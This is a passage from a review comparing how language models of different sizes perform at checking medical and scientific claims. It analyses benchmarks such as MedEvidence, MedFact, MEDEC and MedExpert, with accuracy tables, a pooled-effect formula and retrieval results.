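Qwen3's 15-point lead over Mistral in macro F1 comes almost entirely from the 152 contradicted claims, which make up 7.5% of the test. When there are only two labels, Qwen3 falls slightly behind both other models because it rejects more than a third of the supported claims. Its mistakes are less dangerous, though, because it labeled only two contradicted claims as supported, compared with 32 for Llama and 57 for Mistral.

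All the contradicted claims come from SciFact, and all the claims without enough evidence come from CliniFact. Llama's low score on contradicted claims may therefore reflect a general weakness with contradictions or just trouble with SciFact's wording.

The researchers also tested a small entailment classifier. Its accuracy was 74.3% on SciFact, within the language models' range of 70% to 78%, but only 27.0% on CliniFact, where the language models scored between 79% and 84%. The classifier judged each sentence separately, and the rule for combining its scores ignored the probability that a sentence was neutral. This barely affected accuracy on SciFact, where no claims were labeled "not enough evidence", but greatly reduced it on CliniFact. A system can therefore score well on a test without such claims even if it never recognizes missing evidence.

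Combining the two kinds of model did not help either. The researchers accepted a verdict only when the classifier and the language model agreed, and otherwise answered "not enough evidence". For Qwen3, this rule corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overturned 133 correct ones.

This study does not vary size, but it does show that models of nearly equal size can differ by 15 points in macro F1.

### Reproducing the conclusions of systematic reviews

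Polzak and colleagues did compare models of different sizes, and they used much more difficult evidence. Their benchmark, MedEvidence, was released in May 2025 and is based on systematic reviews by Cochrane, an international organization whose volunteer experts collect the studies on a treatment and assess them together. Three annotators turned conclusions from 100 reviews into 284 questions, each asking whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another.

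The model receives the studies behind the conclusion, in full where the license allows and otherwise as abstracts. It must choose "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". "Uncertain effect" means the reviewers analyzed the data but could not reach a conclusion, and "insufficient data" means they had too little to analyze.

DeepSeek-V3 did best of the 24 models, answering 62.4% of questions correctly, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%, both with a margin of error of about six points. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) added another model for the conference version of the paper and reached the same conclusions about model size.

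The table gives total accuracy for three series of models of different sizes and for the two leading models. The researchers plot total accuracy against size but list exact figures only for separate groups of questions, so the totals in the table combine those figures. The group figures fit 250 scored questions, not 284.

| Model | All questions | Questions with abstracts only | Questions with full texts only |
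|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.0 | 26.9 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 52.0 | 60.8 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52.8 | 59.2 | 44.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.8 | 33.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 36.8 | 57.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.6 | 37.7 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.8 | 60.0 | 38.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.2 | 59.2 | 34.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 62.4 | 63.8 | 46.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.4 | 61.5 | 52.4 |

Polzak and colleagues conclude that accuracy grows substantially from 7B to 70B, with rapidly diminishing returns beyond 70B. The Qwen2.5 series levels off even earlier, gaining 32 points between 7B and 32B but less than one point between 32B and 72B. Llama 3.1 gains 21 points between 8B and 70B, then loses almost six at 405B.

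On the 130 questions with abstracts only, Qwen2.5 32B scored less than one point below GPT-4.1. Every general-purpose model of 32B or more scored between 55% and 64%, except Meta's Llama 4 models, which often didn't follow the answer format. The margin of error is about eight points, so the scores can't be used to rank them. GPT-4.1's lead is larger on the questions with full texts, but there are only 63 of those.

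### Answer format and long documents

The measured gain from the small to the medium models is probably too large, because the scoring counted an answer as wrong unless it exactly matched one of the five options. DeepSeek-V3 lost credit on one question for putting its correct answer in bold. The small models lost much more credit this way. Fewer than 60% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers were in a valid format. Since 33.6% of all its answers were correct, at least 56% of the valid ones were, slightly more than Llama 3.1 70B's overall score of 54.8%. The 8B model may have given valid answers mainly to the easier questions, so this doesn't prove that the two are equally good, but it does suggest that more tolerant scoring would shrink the 21-point gap considerably.

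The Llama 3 models accept only about 8,000 tokens at once, so the researchers gave them the full articles in pieces and had them revise their answer after each piece. Their scores of zero on full texts therefore have little to do with medical judgment either.

Worked examples in the prompt also changed the ranking. With three examples, Llama 3.3 70B rose from 49.2% to 57.9% and DeepSeek-V3 fell from 62.4% to 57.5%, erasing the larger model's 13-point advantage. A longer prompt that asked models to grade the quality of each study lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by nearly 20 points.

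Medical fine-tuning did not help on MedEvidence and usually lowered accuracy. HuatuoGPT-o1 70B, a medical version of Llama 3.1 70B, scored 32.8% overall, 22 points below the original. On questions that came with abstracts only, both models scored 60.0%. The medical model failed almost completely on longer material, so its training seems to have damaged its handling of long inputs or of the answer format rather than its reading of abstracts.

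When the researchers withheld the studies, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell to 32.4% and Qwen2.5 72B's to 38.8%. Picking one of five answers at random would give 20%.

### Where models of every size fail

Some questions require the model to combine numbers across studies. An example from Polzak and colleagues asks whether more people survive cardiac arrest if an untrained bystander gives continuous chest compressions than if the bystander pauses for rescue breaths. None of the three trials found a significant difference, so a model answered "no difference". The review's answer was "higher", because the combined result showed that survival was 1.21 times as likely with continuous compressions (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46).

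In the simplest method for pooling results, each study i has an estimated effect θ, usually the logarithm of a risk ratio, and a standard error SE. The pooled effect and its standard error are

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i w_i\theta_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad SE(\hat\theta)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i}}, \qquad w_i=\frac{1}{SE_i^2}$$

More precise studies get more weight, and each added study makes the pooled result more precise. Suppose three equally precise trials each found a ratio of 1.21. To produce the pooled interval above, each trial would need an interval of about 0.88 to 1.66, which includes 1, the value for no effect. Each trial would be inconclusive alone, but the pooled result would be significant. A model that counts how many studies found a significant effect will miss the pooled effect.

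The models had the most trouble with "uncertain effect", which they often confused with "no difference". In one study, schools either tested pupils who had been in contact with a COVID-19 case every day or sent them home for ten days. The infection rate with daily testing was 0.96 times the rate with isolation, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.22, so daily testing could have led to anything from a quarter fewer infections to about a fifth more. Many test results were also missing, so the reviewers called the effect uncertain. None of the 24 models got the question right. DeepSeek-V3 answered "no difference" and relied on the figure for infections with symptoms, although the question was about all infections.

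Polzak and colleagues attribute such failures to a lack of skepticism toward weak evidence. They report that DeepSeek-V3 was right on 92% of questions when every study agreed with the review's answer and on 41% when none did. This comparison is partly circular because DeepSeek-V3 itself judged whether each study agreed, by answering the question from that study alone. For a question with only one study, a wrong answer from DeepSeek-V3 would usually count as a disagreement. All models also did worse when the reviewers rated the evidence as less certain, and that finding doesn't have this problem.

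Three clinicians each answered 20 of the questions, taking about ten minutes per question, and averaged 71.7%. That is higher than any model scored with the basic prompt, but 60 answers are too few to establish a nine-point lead over DeepSeek-V3.

### The evidence-based Chinese MedFact

Two Chinese medical benchmarks from September 2025 share the name MedFact. *MedFact* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models find errors in medical texts, by default without evidence. *MEDFACT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) supplies evidence for each claim.

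Chen, Wang and colleagues had a language model answer 1,321 questions from a Chinese medical website and split the answers into 7,409 claims. They searched the web for each claim, and another model, GLM-4-Long, condensed the top three results into an evidence passage. GLM-4-Long also proposed a label, which two students with medical backgrounds reviewed and corrected. The labels are "supported", "partially supported", "refuted", "uncertain" (the evidence is related but doesn't settle the claim) and "not applicable" (the evidence is irrelevant).

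| Model | Accuracy | Macro F1 | F1 on "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 88.9 | 77.0 | 69.7 |
| *Prompted* | | | |
| GLM-4 32B | 70.0 | 46.8 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4o | 67.5 | 46.5 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.0 | 42.8 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.7 | 41.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 54.8 | 40.3 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 67.7 | 37.4 | 14.1 |
| *Fine-tuned* | | | |
| Qwen3 4B | 68.5 | 44.7 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.5 | 43.5 | 48.8 |
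| Qwen3 8B | 65.7 | 41.3 | 48.0 |

Two pairs of models in the study allow a comparison by size, although it has no size series among the prompted models. Qwen3 32B uses about ten times as many active parameters as the 30B mixture of experts but scores less than one point higher in macro F1. After fine-tuning, Qwen3 8B scores 3.3 points lower than Qwen3 4B. Chance in training could explain that difference, since each model has only one result, but neither pair shows much benefit from size.

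After fine-tuning, Qwen3 4B outperforms the larger DeepSeek-V3, which fits Chen, Wang and colleagues' observation that small models outperform larger ones once fine-tuned. But GLM-4 32B and GPT-4o, which were not fine-tuned, still score about two points higher than the fine-tuned Qwen3 4B.

DeepSeek-V3's poor result comes from the rarer labels. It does slightly better than GLM-4 32B on "supported" and "partially supported", which together cover 86% of the test claims. But only about 15 of the 1,159 test claims are refuted, so a few verdicts on those can change macro F1 by several points. Accuracy is no better a guide, because a model that labelled every claim "supported" would score 64%.

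GLM-4 32B may also have had an advantage because a model from the same family proposed the labels. The students could change them, but they may have kept the suggested label in debatable cases.

Some cases are debatable. The claim that liver disease may turn urine as dark as tea came with a passage stating that dark or orange urine may indicate liver dysfunction. GLM-4-Long proposed "partially supported", while the students chose "uncertain". A clearer example of "uncertain" is a claim about the normal range of a liver enzyme, with evidence that describes the enzyme but gives no range. Models wrongly labeled that claim "partially supported".

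Reasoning mode lowered macro F1 for both Qwen3 models, from 41.2 to 32.3 for the 32B model and from 40.3 to 37.9 for the 30B model. The 30B model's accuracy still rose by almost nine points because it got better at recognizing supported claims, though it got worse at most of the other labels.

### Two reports of the same trial

One clinical trial can produce several papers, and a model that treats them as separate trials will overestimate how much evidence there is. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested this in October 2026 with GPT-5.5 and four open models of 4B or 8B parameters.

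One example concerns erenumab, a drug for preventing migraine. The researchers started with the main report of a trial called STRIVE, then added either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a different trial, ARISE. In one task, the model had to identify which of the two additions came from an independent study. In another, it assessed all the evidence for the claim and stated whether the added report was independent corroboration.

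GPT-5.5 identified the independent trial every time in all three main examples. But when it assessed the evidence, it counted the second report of the same trial as independent in all 15 attempts. It did not count exact copies of a passage as independent. In both examples where Qwen3 4B gave usable answers, it also identified the independent trial correctly and then counted the second report as independent.

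In each of two further examples, asking the models to group reports by trial reduced GPT-5.5's errors from four out of five attempts to none, and it still gave credit to independent trials. Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B still counted a report from the same trial as independent every time, while Ministral 3 8B stopped doing so in the one example where its answers could be compared. In another test, Qwen3 4B kept making this mistake even when the prompt explained that the report came from the same trial.

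The study doesn't compare models from the same family at different sizes, and the researchers repeated each example five times, so the number of attempts overstates the amount of evidence. The results still suggest that the most capable model could use an instruction that the two 4B models could not. Without the instruction, it made the same error as they did.

GPT-5.5 handled other kinds of mismatch well. It disregarded a positive result for the cancer drug olaparib in patients who had relapsed, because the claim was about first-line treatment. It also treated a trial in which high-dose vitamin D led to more falls as conflicting with a claim that vitamin D prevents them. Counting one trial as two can still leave the verdict correct, since the claim may be true with only one trial supporting it, so an ordinary accuracy score would not reveal the problem.

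### Whether the gains on SciFact carry over

High scores on SciFact don't carry over to harder evidence. In Kumar's tests, GPT-4o had a macro F1 of 85.6 on SciFact but 53.2 on HealthVer, whose claims come from web searches. GPT-5, the newer model, scored lower on both, with 77.9 and 42.4.

The gain from size partly carries over to medical claims. Qwen2.5 72B scored 32.1 points higher than the 7B model on SciFact and 32.8 points higher on MedEvidence. The two tests are scored differently, so the similarity of these gains is a coincidence, but on both tests the 72B model was clearly more useful with the prompts used. Trouble following the prompt may have lowered the 7B model's score on both tests.

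Models larger than about 32B do not consistently score better on the harder tests. Qwen2.5 72B matches the 32B model on MedEvidence, Llama 3.1 405B scores below the 70B model, and DeepSeek-V3 scores below the much smaller GLM-4 32B on the Chinese claims. The main result in favor of very large models is DeepSeek-V3's first place on MedEvidence, but its lead over Llama 3.3 70B disappeared with three worked examples. An open model of around 32B is therefore a reasonable choice for short abstracts. For long articles or conflicting trials, moving from 32B to 70B or 400B is unlikely to fix the errors, because the larger models also mistake uncertain results for evidence of no effect.

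## Checking claims when the evidence is missing or must be found

In most of the tests so far, the model received a document chosen for the claim. Without one, it has to answer from memory, or search for evidence and judge whether the results settle the claim. Size could matter more when a model works from memory, because larger models generally store more facts. A successful search should shrink that advantage, since even a small model can read an answer in the retrieved text. But searches also return passages that are on topic but don't settle the claim. A model with more knowledge may recognize this, or it may follow a misleading passage even when the answer it remembers is correct.

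### Health claims from memory and with a search

In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, Deka and Singh (2026) tested models on 1,752 health claims from five collections, including SciFact, HealthVer and PubHealth. The models labeled each claim "supported", "contradicted" or "unaddressed". In one condition, they saw only the claim. In the other, a program turned the claim into a query for PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts, reranked the results and added the top ones to the prompt. All models received the same stored search results.

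The table gives macro F1 for a plain prompt and the average over four prompts. Two of the four include worked examples, and two ask the model to first identify the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome. A dash means that some or all of the runs were missing or unusable.

| Model | Claim only, plain prompt | With PubMed, plain prompt | Claim only, four prompts | With PubMed, four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
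| Qwen3.5 2B | 31.8 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 35.9 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 41.8 | 35.5 | 38.1 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 43.1 | 43.1 | 39.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 45.0 | 39.3 | 43.6 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3.5 35B (3B active) | 44.4 | 39.3 | 41.1 | – |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 33.4 | 29.5 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 41.1 | – | 37.6 | – |
| Gemma 4 26B (4B active) | 40.2 | 38.3 | 40.3 | 38.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 41.7 | 39.6 | 42.2 | 40.1 |

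Larger models are better at checking claims from memory. Averaged over the four prompts, Qwen3.5 scores 10.3 points higher at 27B than at 2B, or about nine points per tenfold increase in size, and the largest Gemma 4 model scores 7.2 points higher than the smallest. More than half of the Qwen3.5 gain comes above 4B, the size at which Qwen3 had almost stopped improving on LLM-AggreFact.

Total size seems to matter here, not only active parameters, in the mixture-of-experts models. Gemma 4 26B uses about 4B parameters per token but beats the ordinary 12B model by almost three points. Qwen3.5 35B, with 3B active parameters, beats the 9B model by about one point. This is expected in a test of memory, because a model can store facts in all of its weights, although differences in training could also contribute.

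With search results in the prompt, the gain from size falls to 4.6 points for Qwen3.5 and 5.5 for Gemma 4. The gap narrows partly because the larger models get worse. Qwen3.5 27B loses 3.1 points on average, while the 2B model gains 2.6. The prompt told the models to rely on retrieved evidence over their prior knowledge when the evidence was sufficient, and a model that knows more can lose more correct answers by following a misleading abstract. The pattern is uneven, though, since the 9B model gains slightly and the 4B model loses slightly. With 1,752 claims, differences of one or two points could be chance.

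All of these scores are low. Picking one of the three labels at random would give a macro F1 of about 32, so the 2B model is barely above guessing. The best untrained model, Qwen3.5 27B, reached an accuracy of 48.3%, slightly below the 48.6% that would come from labeling every claim as supported.

The labels explain some of this. "Unaddressed" means that the reference evidence doesn't settle the claim, and a model can't determine what that evidence leaves out without seeing it. One of the worked examples is also confusing. Its claim is that French lay people and health professionals "uniformly agree" on when a doctor may breach confidentiality, but the accompanying study found that they disagreed sharply. The reasoning concludes that they disagree, yet the label is "unaddressed" because the study concerns ethical attitudes. A model that learned from this example might use that label for claims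 the evidence contradicts.

Supplying the right evidence helps far more than using a larger model. In separate runs where language models gave only a label, macro F1 was 33.1 with the claim alone, 34.3 with PubMed abstracts and 64.8 with the reference evidence. The reference evidence added almost 32 points over the claim alone, three times what Qwen3.5 gained between 2B and 27B parameters.

BioBERT, a biomedical classifier with only about 110 million parameters, scored 56.0 when given only the claim, after training on the same collections. It probably learned little medicine and mostly picked up which kinds of claim tend to get which label. In PubHealth, for example, every news-agency headline has the label "true", and a classifier can learn to recognize a headline by its wording. BioBERT beats the best language model not trained on these collections on HealthVer and PubHealth, the two largest,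 but loses on the other three.

Fine-tuning also reduced the effect of size. Gemma 4 E4B, with about 4B effective parameters, scored 47.6 without a search, compared with 48.3 for the 31B version. But only 13 of the 40 main fine-tuning runs produced usable output, so these are the best results from an unreliable process. The only closed model in the study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also gave too many invalid or missing answers to allow a fair comparison between open and closed models.

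### When the search helps and when it distracts

Deka and Singh also measured how much of the benefit of good evidence a search recovers. For claim i, let p^C be the probability that a classifier gives to the correct label from the claim alone, p^R the probability with the retrieved abstracts and p^G the probability with the reference evidence. H is the set of claims for which the reference evidence helps. The utility recovery is

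$$UR=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\text{clip}\left(\frac{p_i^R-p_i^C}{p_i^G-p_i^C+\epsilon},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and "clip" limits each value to the range from −1 to 1. Suppose that the probability of the correct label is 40% from the claim alone, 80% with the reference evidence and 60% with the search results. The search has then recovered half of the benefit, for a value of 0.5. A negative value means that the search made the correct label less likely.

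The table shows this measure alongside the macro F1 of the language models that gave only a label.

| Collection | Claims | Utility recovery | F1, claim only | F1, with PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 105 | 0.68 | 11.8 | 50.2 |
| SciFact | 90 | 0.44 | 29.1 | 48.6 |
| HealthFC | 73 | −0.22 | 33.5 | 47.1 |
| HealthVer | 510 | −0.03 | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| PubHealth | 974 | −0.38 | 25.7 | 22.4 |

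PubMedQA gains the most because its claims are based on the titles of research articles. The search found the original article for about 90% of them, so the task was again to check a claim against a supplied document. For SciFact, the search apparently never found the original, yet scores still rose by almost 20 points. This may be a matching error, because SciFact doesn't identify its abstracts by PubMed number. Other studies of the same question could also have provided enough evidence.

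PubHealth consists largely of news and rumors, which medical abstracts rarely address. One claim attributed a train crash involving members of Congress to a "Deep State" plot. Qwen3.6 27B answered "contradicted" from memory but changed its answer to "unaddressed" after reading the PubMed results. The search helped the same model with the claim that low chloride in the blood is a risk factor for death from heart disease, where it changed its answer from "unaddressed" to the correct "supported".

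On HealthFC, the search made the classifiers less accurate but raised the language models' score by almost 14 points, so a negative utility value for a small classifier doesn't mean that a search will harm every fact-checker. Language models may be better at ignoring irrelevant abstracts, but with only 73 claims, their gain is uncertain.

More than half of the test claims come from PubHealth, so the overall effect of the search depends heavily on the mix of collections. Using the search only for PubMedQA and SciFact, the two collections with positive utility, would have raised the language models' score from 33.1 to 38.1. Deka and Singh chose those two after seeing the test results, so a working system would probably gain less.

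### Errors in long medical answers

Chatbot answers to patients are harder to check than these short claims. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) used MedExpert, a set of 540 long answers about mental health and prenatal care in which clinicians had marked factual errors. A program split each answer into claims and looked up ten passages for each claim in a collection of 30 million passages from PubMed, medical textbooks and a clinical reference work. The fact-checker then labelled each claim "supported", "refuted", "no evidence" or "ambiguous". A sentence counted as flagged if any of its claims was labelled "refuted".

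For the main comparison, five clinicians rechecked 225 sentences that the original annotators had marked as wrong. They confirmed 86 as factual errors and judged the other 139 factually correct. The table lists the models by size, with the closed model last. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Errors found (of 86) | False alarms (of 139) | Precision | Recall | F1 | Sound reasoning |
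|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3 24B | 30 | 25 | 54.5 | 34.9 | 42.6 | 64% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7 | 6 | 53.8 | 8.1 | 14.1 | 67% |
| MedGemma 27B | 14 | 11 | 56.0 | 16.3 | 25.2 | 71% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 19 | 11 | 63.3 | 22.1 | 32.8 | 79% |
| Mistral Small 4 119B | 17 | 12 | 58.6 | 19.8 | 29.6 | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22 | 17 | 56.4 | 25.6 | 35.2 | 89% |

Mistral Small 3, the smallest model, found the most errors but also raised the most false alarms. Compared with GPT-5.4, it caught eight more errors and wrongly flagged eight more correct sentences. Its lead in balanced accuracy is less than two points, 58.4 against 56.7. The differences in recall and F1 between the two models are not statistically significant. The results don't show that a smaller model is better at this task, and they give no sign that a much stronger one helps.

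F1 is a poor guide here because flagging all 225 sentences would give an F1 of 55.3, well above every model in the table, with a precision of 38% and a recall of 100%. The 139 correct sentences are also unusually difficult, because a clinician had originally objected to each one. On the full dataset, where clinicians had marked only about 2% of sentences as wrong, GPT-5.4 had a recall of 17.0% and a precision of under 6%. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real errors that the clinicians missed.

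Huang and colleagues attribute Mistral's high recall mostly to lucky guessing, because its written reasoning was sound for only 64% of claims. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the reasoning, and it agreed only moderately with human annotators (kappa 0.57). Mistral often drew conclusions beyond the evidence, which could explain some of the extra claims it flagged. But Gemma 3 27B did this even more often and found the fewest errors, so faulty inference can't be the whole explanation.

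More reasoning did not help GPT-5.4 find more errors. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased its reasoning tokens from about 57,000 to 466,000, but recall stayed at 25.6%. Huang and colleagues describe the extra reasoning as wasted on hedging. However, F1 rose from 35.2 to 37.3, which implies that the extra reasoning reduced false alarms from 17 to 10. The F1 improvement is small for such a small test.

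Poor evidence contributes a lot to the missed errors. Only 14.5% of the passages found by the best search method were relevant, reliable, matched to the right patients and clear about whether the claim was true. With that method, GPT-5.4 caught 81% of the refuted claims in SciFact but only 34% in COVID-Fact. The collection it searched contains about 90% of SciFact's source articles and 14% of COVID-Fact's sources.

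Searching the web instead lowered recall on MedExpert from 25.6% to between 15% and 17%. One claim was that dizziness on standing is "also known as orthostatic hypotension". Textbook passages define orthostatic hypotension as a drop in blood pressure, which may cause dizziness or no symptoms at all, and GPT-5.4 correctly refuted the claim. A hospital's web page used the two terms interchangeably, and the model marked the claim as supported after reading the web results.

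### Noticing an error and locating it

The main test in MedFact, a Chinese benchmark by He and colleagues, removes the search step. The benchmark contains 2,116 medical texts, half of which have a single error. For example, one text lists intermittent cardiac arrest as a symptom of varicose veins. The model has to identify whether a text contains an error and, if so, locate it.

The table gives results for prompts without worked examples. Balanced accuracy is calculated from the published precision and recall. The last column shows how often the model also located the error when it correctly flagged a text as erroneous.

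| Model | F1, any error | Balanced accuracy | F1, location | Flagged errors located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical professionals | 75.2 | 75.8 | 70.1 | 90% |
| *Open* | | | | |
| II-Medical 8B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 29.1 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52.0 | 65.0 | 46.0 | 85% |
| Qwen3 235B | 69.4 | 68.4 | 60.1 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 68.5 | 58.1 | 60.5 | 83% |
| *Closed* | | | | |
| GPT-4.5 | 69.7 | 64.7 | 62.1 | 84% |
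| o1 | 67.1 | 69.0 | 62.2 | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.6 | 51.3 | 60.1 | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 69.5 | 61.8 | 24.8 | 27% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6, reasoning mode | 71.4 | 69.4 | 67.1 | 91% |

Flagging every text as containing an error would give an F1 of 66.7, so similar F1 scores are weak evidence that two models are equally good at noticing errors. II-Medical 8B, a small model trained for medicine, has an F1 of 63.6, against 69.7 for GPT-4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged almost every text, including 97% of those with errors and 95% of the correct ones. Qwen2.5 72B has the lowest F1 in the table because it flagged few texts, yet its balanced accuracy is slightly higher than GPT-4.5's.

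The 8B model was weak at locating errors. When it correctly flagged a text, it pointed to the actual error only 36% of the time, compared with more than 80% for most of the larger models. In most of these cases, it objected to something else. Grok 4 did even worse, so a low score on location doesn't always come from small size. It may reflect trouble with the answer format or with the instruction to identify a single error.

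Qwen3 235B comes within about one point of the best closed model in balanced accuracy, but the test may favor it. He and colleagues removed every text that a group of seven models all classified correctly. The group included GPT-4.5, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao, so these models had judged all the removed texts correctly. Qwen3 235B and II-Medical 8B were not in the group and would probably have got some of those texts wrong. The gap between the 8B model and the closed models could therefore be larger than measured.

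Retrieval did help on MedFact. With three related texts in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's F1 for locating errors rose from 60.5 to 68.2. These texts came from the same pool as the test items, so they may have included near-copies of the text being checked, with the error corrected. When He and colleagues used medical journals and clinical guidelines instead, F1 rose only to 62.2 and the model found fewer errors than with no search. As with PubMed, evidence from an authoritative source helped little unless it addressed the exact point in dispute.

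DeepSeek-R1 flagged errors even more often when several copies of it debated the text. Its recall for noticing errors rose from 91.0% to 95.7%, but precision fell from 54.9% to 53.1%. According to He and colleagues, this "over-criticism" may occur because a model in a debate makes a visible contribution when it proposes a new error, but not when it agrees that the text is fine.

### Clinical notes that differ by one sentence

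Research on finding errors in clinical notes grew out of MEDIQA-CORR, a 2024 competition, and MEDEC, the larger public dataset that followed it. MEDEC contains clinical notes with deliberately inserted errors, such as a changed diagnosis or treatment. The leading systems at the time used large closed models with retrieval or carefully optimized prompts. These systems were scored one note at a time, which can hide a tendency to flag everything.

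Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, instead compared each faulty note with its correct version. In one pair, the notes differ only in whether the cause of an infection is *Haemophilus influenzae*, the correct answer, or *Streptococcus pneumoniae*. The model judges the notes separately and succeeds only if it flags the faulty note and clears the correct one. The share of pairs in which it does both is the both-correct rate:

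$$BCR=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat y_{e,i}=1 \text{ and } \hat y_{c,i}=0\right]$$

Here ŷ is 1 if the model reports an error, e marks the faulty note, c marks the correct one, and N is the number of pairs. A model that flags every note has an F1 of about 67 on balanced data but a both-correct rate of zero. Flipping a fair coin for each note gives a both-correct rate of 25%.

Zhang and Beheshti tested 15 open models in three size tiers (3B to 8B, 27B to 32B, and 70B) on four test sets in English, Chinese and Japanese, one of them from MEDEC. The models had no documents to consult and no worked examples. The table covers the 12 models that have a smaller or larger version in the same family, with results averaged over all test sets and four combinations of prompt and sampling method.

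| Model | Both-correct rate | Faulty notes flagged | Correct notes cleared | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 17.0 | 83.5 | 27.8 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.1 | 56.4 | 49.4 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 28.0 | 69.4 | 51.4 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.2 | 84.1 | 17.5 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.6 | 70.9 | 34.5 | 52.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.0 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.6 | 94.2 | 7.2 | 50.7 |
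| Gemma 3 27B | 10.2 | 85.2 | 21.0 | 53.1 |
| MedGemma 4B | 15.0 | 66.5 | 38.6 | 52.6 |
| MedGemma 27B | 23.1 | 61.2 | 56.0 | 58.6 |
| UltraMedical 8B | 20.0 | 43.4 | 65.0 | 54.2 |
| UltraMedical 70B | 25.7 | 47.0 | 73.5 | 60.3 |

The largest model in every family does best, though Qwen3 8B does worse than Qwen3 4B. Balanced accuracy rises by about three to seven points per tenfold increase in size between the smallest and largest models. Even so, only Qwen3 32B and UltraMedical 70B have a both-correct rate above 25%.

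A model that gets both notes right in fewer than 25% of pairs isn't necessarily doing worse than guessing. Flagging 90% of notes at random would get both right in only 9% of pairs and both wrong in another 9%. The difference between these two shares is a fairer measure of skill. It equals the share of faulty notes flagged plus the share of correct notes cleared, minus 100%. Qwen3 32B gets both notes right in 28% of pairs and both wrong in roughly 7%, a difference of about 21 points, so it does have some skill. For Gemma 3 4B, the difference is only 1.4 points.

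Medical training sometimes helped more than extra size. MedGemma 27B more than doubled the both-correct rate of Gemma 3 27B, and even MedGemma 4B did better than the general 27B model. The medical model did better in four of the five pairs of medical and general models. Training on medical text should help when the task depends on medical knowledge, but some of the gain comes from the fact that the medical models tended less to flag everything.

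The prompt could matter as much as either. On one English set, Llama 3.1 70B's both-correct rate ranged from 9.0% to 45.2% across the four settings. Two of them included an instruction to answer "no error" when the evidence was ambiguous, which made several models flag too few errors instead of too many.

Unlike II-Medical 8B on MedFact, these models usually quoted the right sentence. When a model flagged both notes in a pair from the MEDEC set, it quoted the faulty sentence in about 70% of cases on average, compared with about 13% for a random choice. This may be easier than it sounds, because a diagnosis or treatment stands out in a clinical note and the prompt lists the kinds of error to look for. A model can therefore pick out the sentence most likely to contain an error without knowing whether it does.

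Zhang and Beheshti ran one closed model, GPT-5 mini, on the MEDEC notes. It judged both notes in a pair correctly 42.3% of the time, compared with 24.3% for the best open model. This lead doesn't show up in F1, where GPT-5 mini scored 66 and Gemma 3 4B scored above 65 by flagging almost everything. The gap can't be attributed to size, because GPT-5 mini also writes out its reasoning and is newer than most of the open models. Newer open models could well be closer.

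### Invented citations

HALLMARK, a benchmark of real and invented citations, tests models' memory outside medicine. An invented citation can have a plausible title, authors and journal, so a model without a search tool has to judge from memory whether the paper exists. Qwen3 models from 4B to 32B flagged nearly every citation, real or invented, and the larger ones did no better. Few papers are well known enough for a 32B model to have memorized their exact details, so looking citations up in a database is likely to help more than using a somewhat larger model.

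## Training small models to check facts and reading their internal activity

A developer can train a small model to check facts instead of choosing a larger one. A trained 0.6B model came within three points of its 30B teacher on LLM-AggreFact, and a fine-tuned 4B model came within two points of GPT-4o on Chinese medical claims. However, both tests closely resembled the training material, and whether training can replace size depends on how much of the gain carries over to other data.

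### How MiniCheck learns

Labeled examples of real errors are scarce, so MiniCheck's developers used GPT-4 to create synthetic ones. They wanted examples that a classifier can't solve by finding one similar sentence in the document. Their first method starts from a claim written by a person:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into single facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination.
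3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all of these sentences in its own words. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes more documents, each with one of the sentences left out. One fact then loses its support, which makes the whole claim unsupported.

In an invented example, the fact is that a museum opened before a war. One sentence dates the museum's opening to 1935, and the other dates the start of the war to 1939. If either sentence is removed, the fact no longer follows. GPT-4 also checks whether the remaining sentence and the claim's other facts still imply that fact, and the developers keep the document only if they don't.

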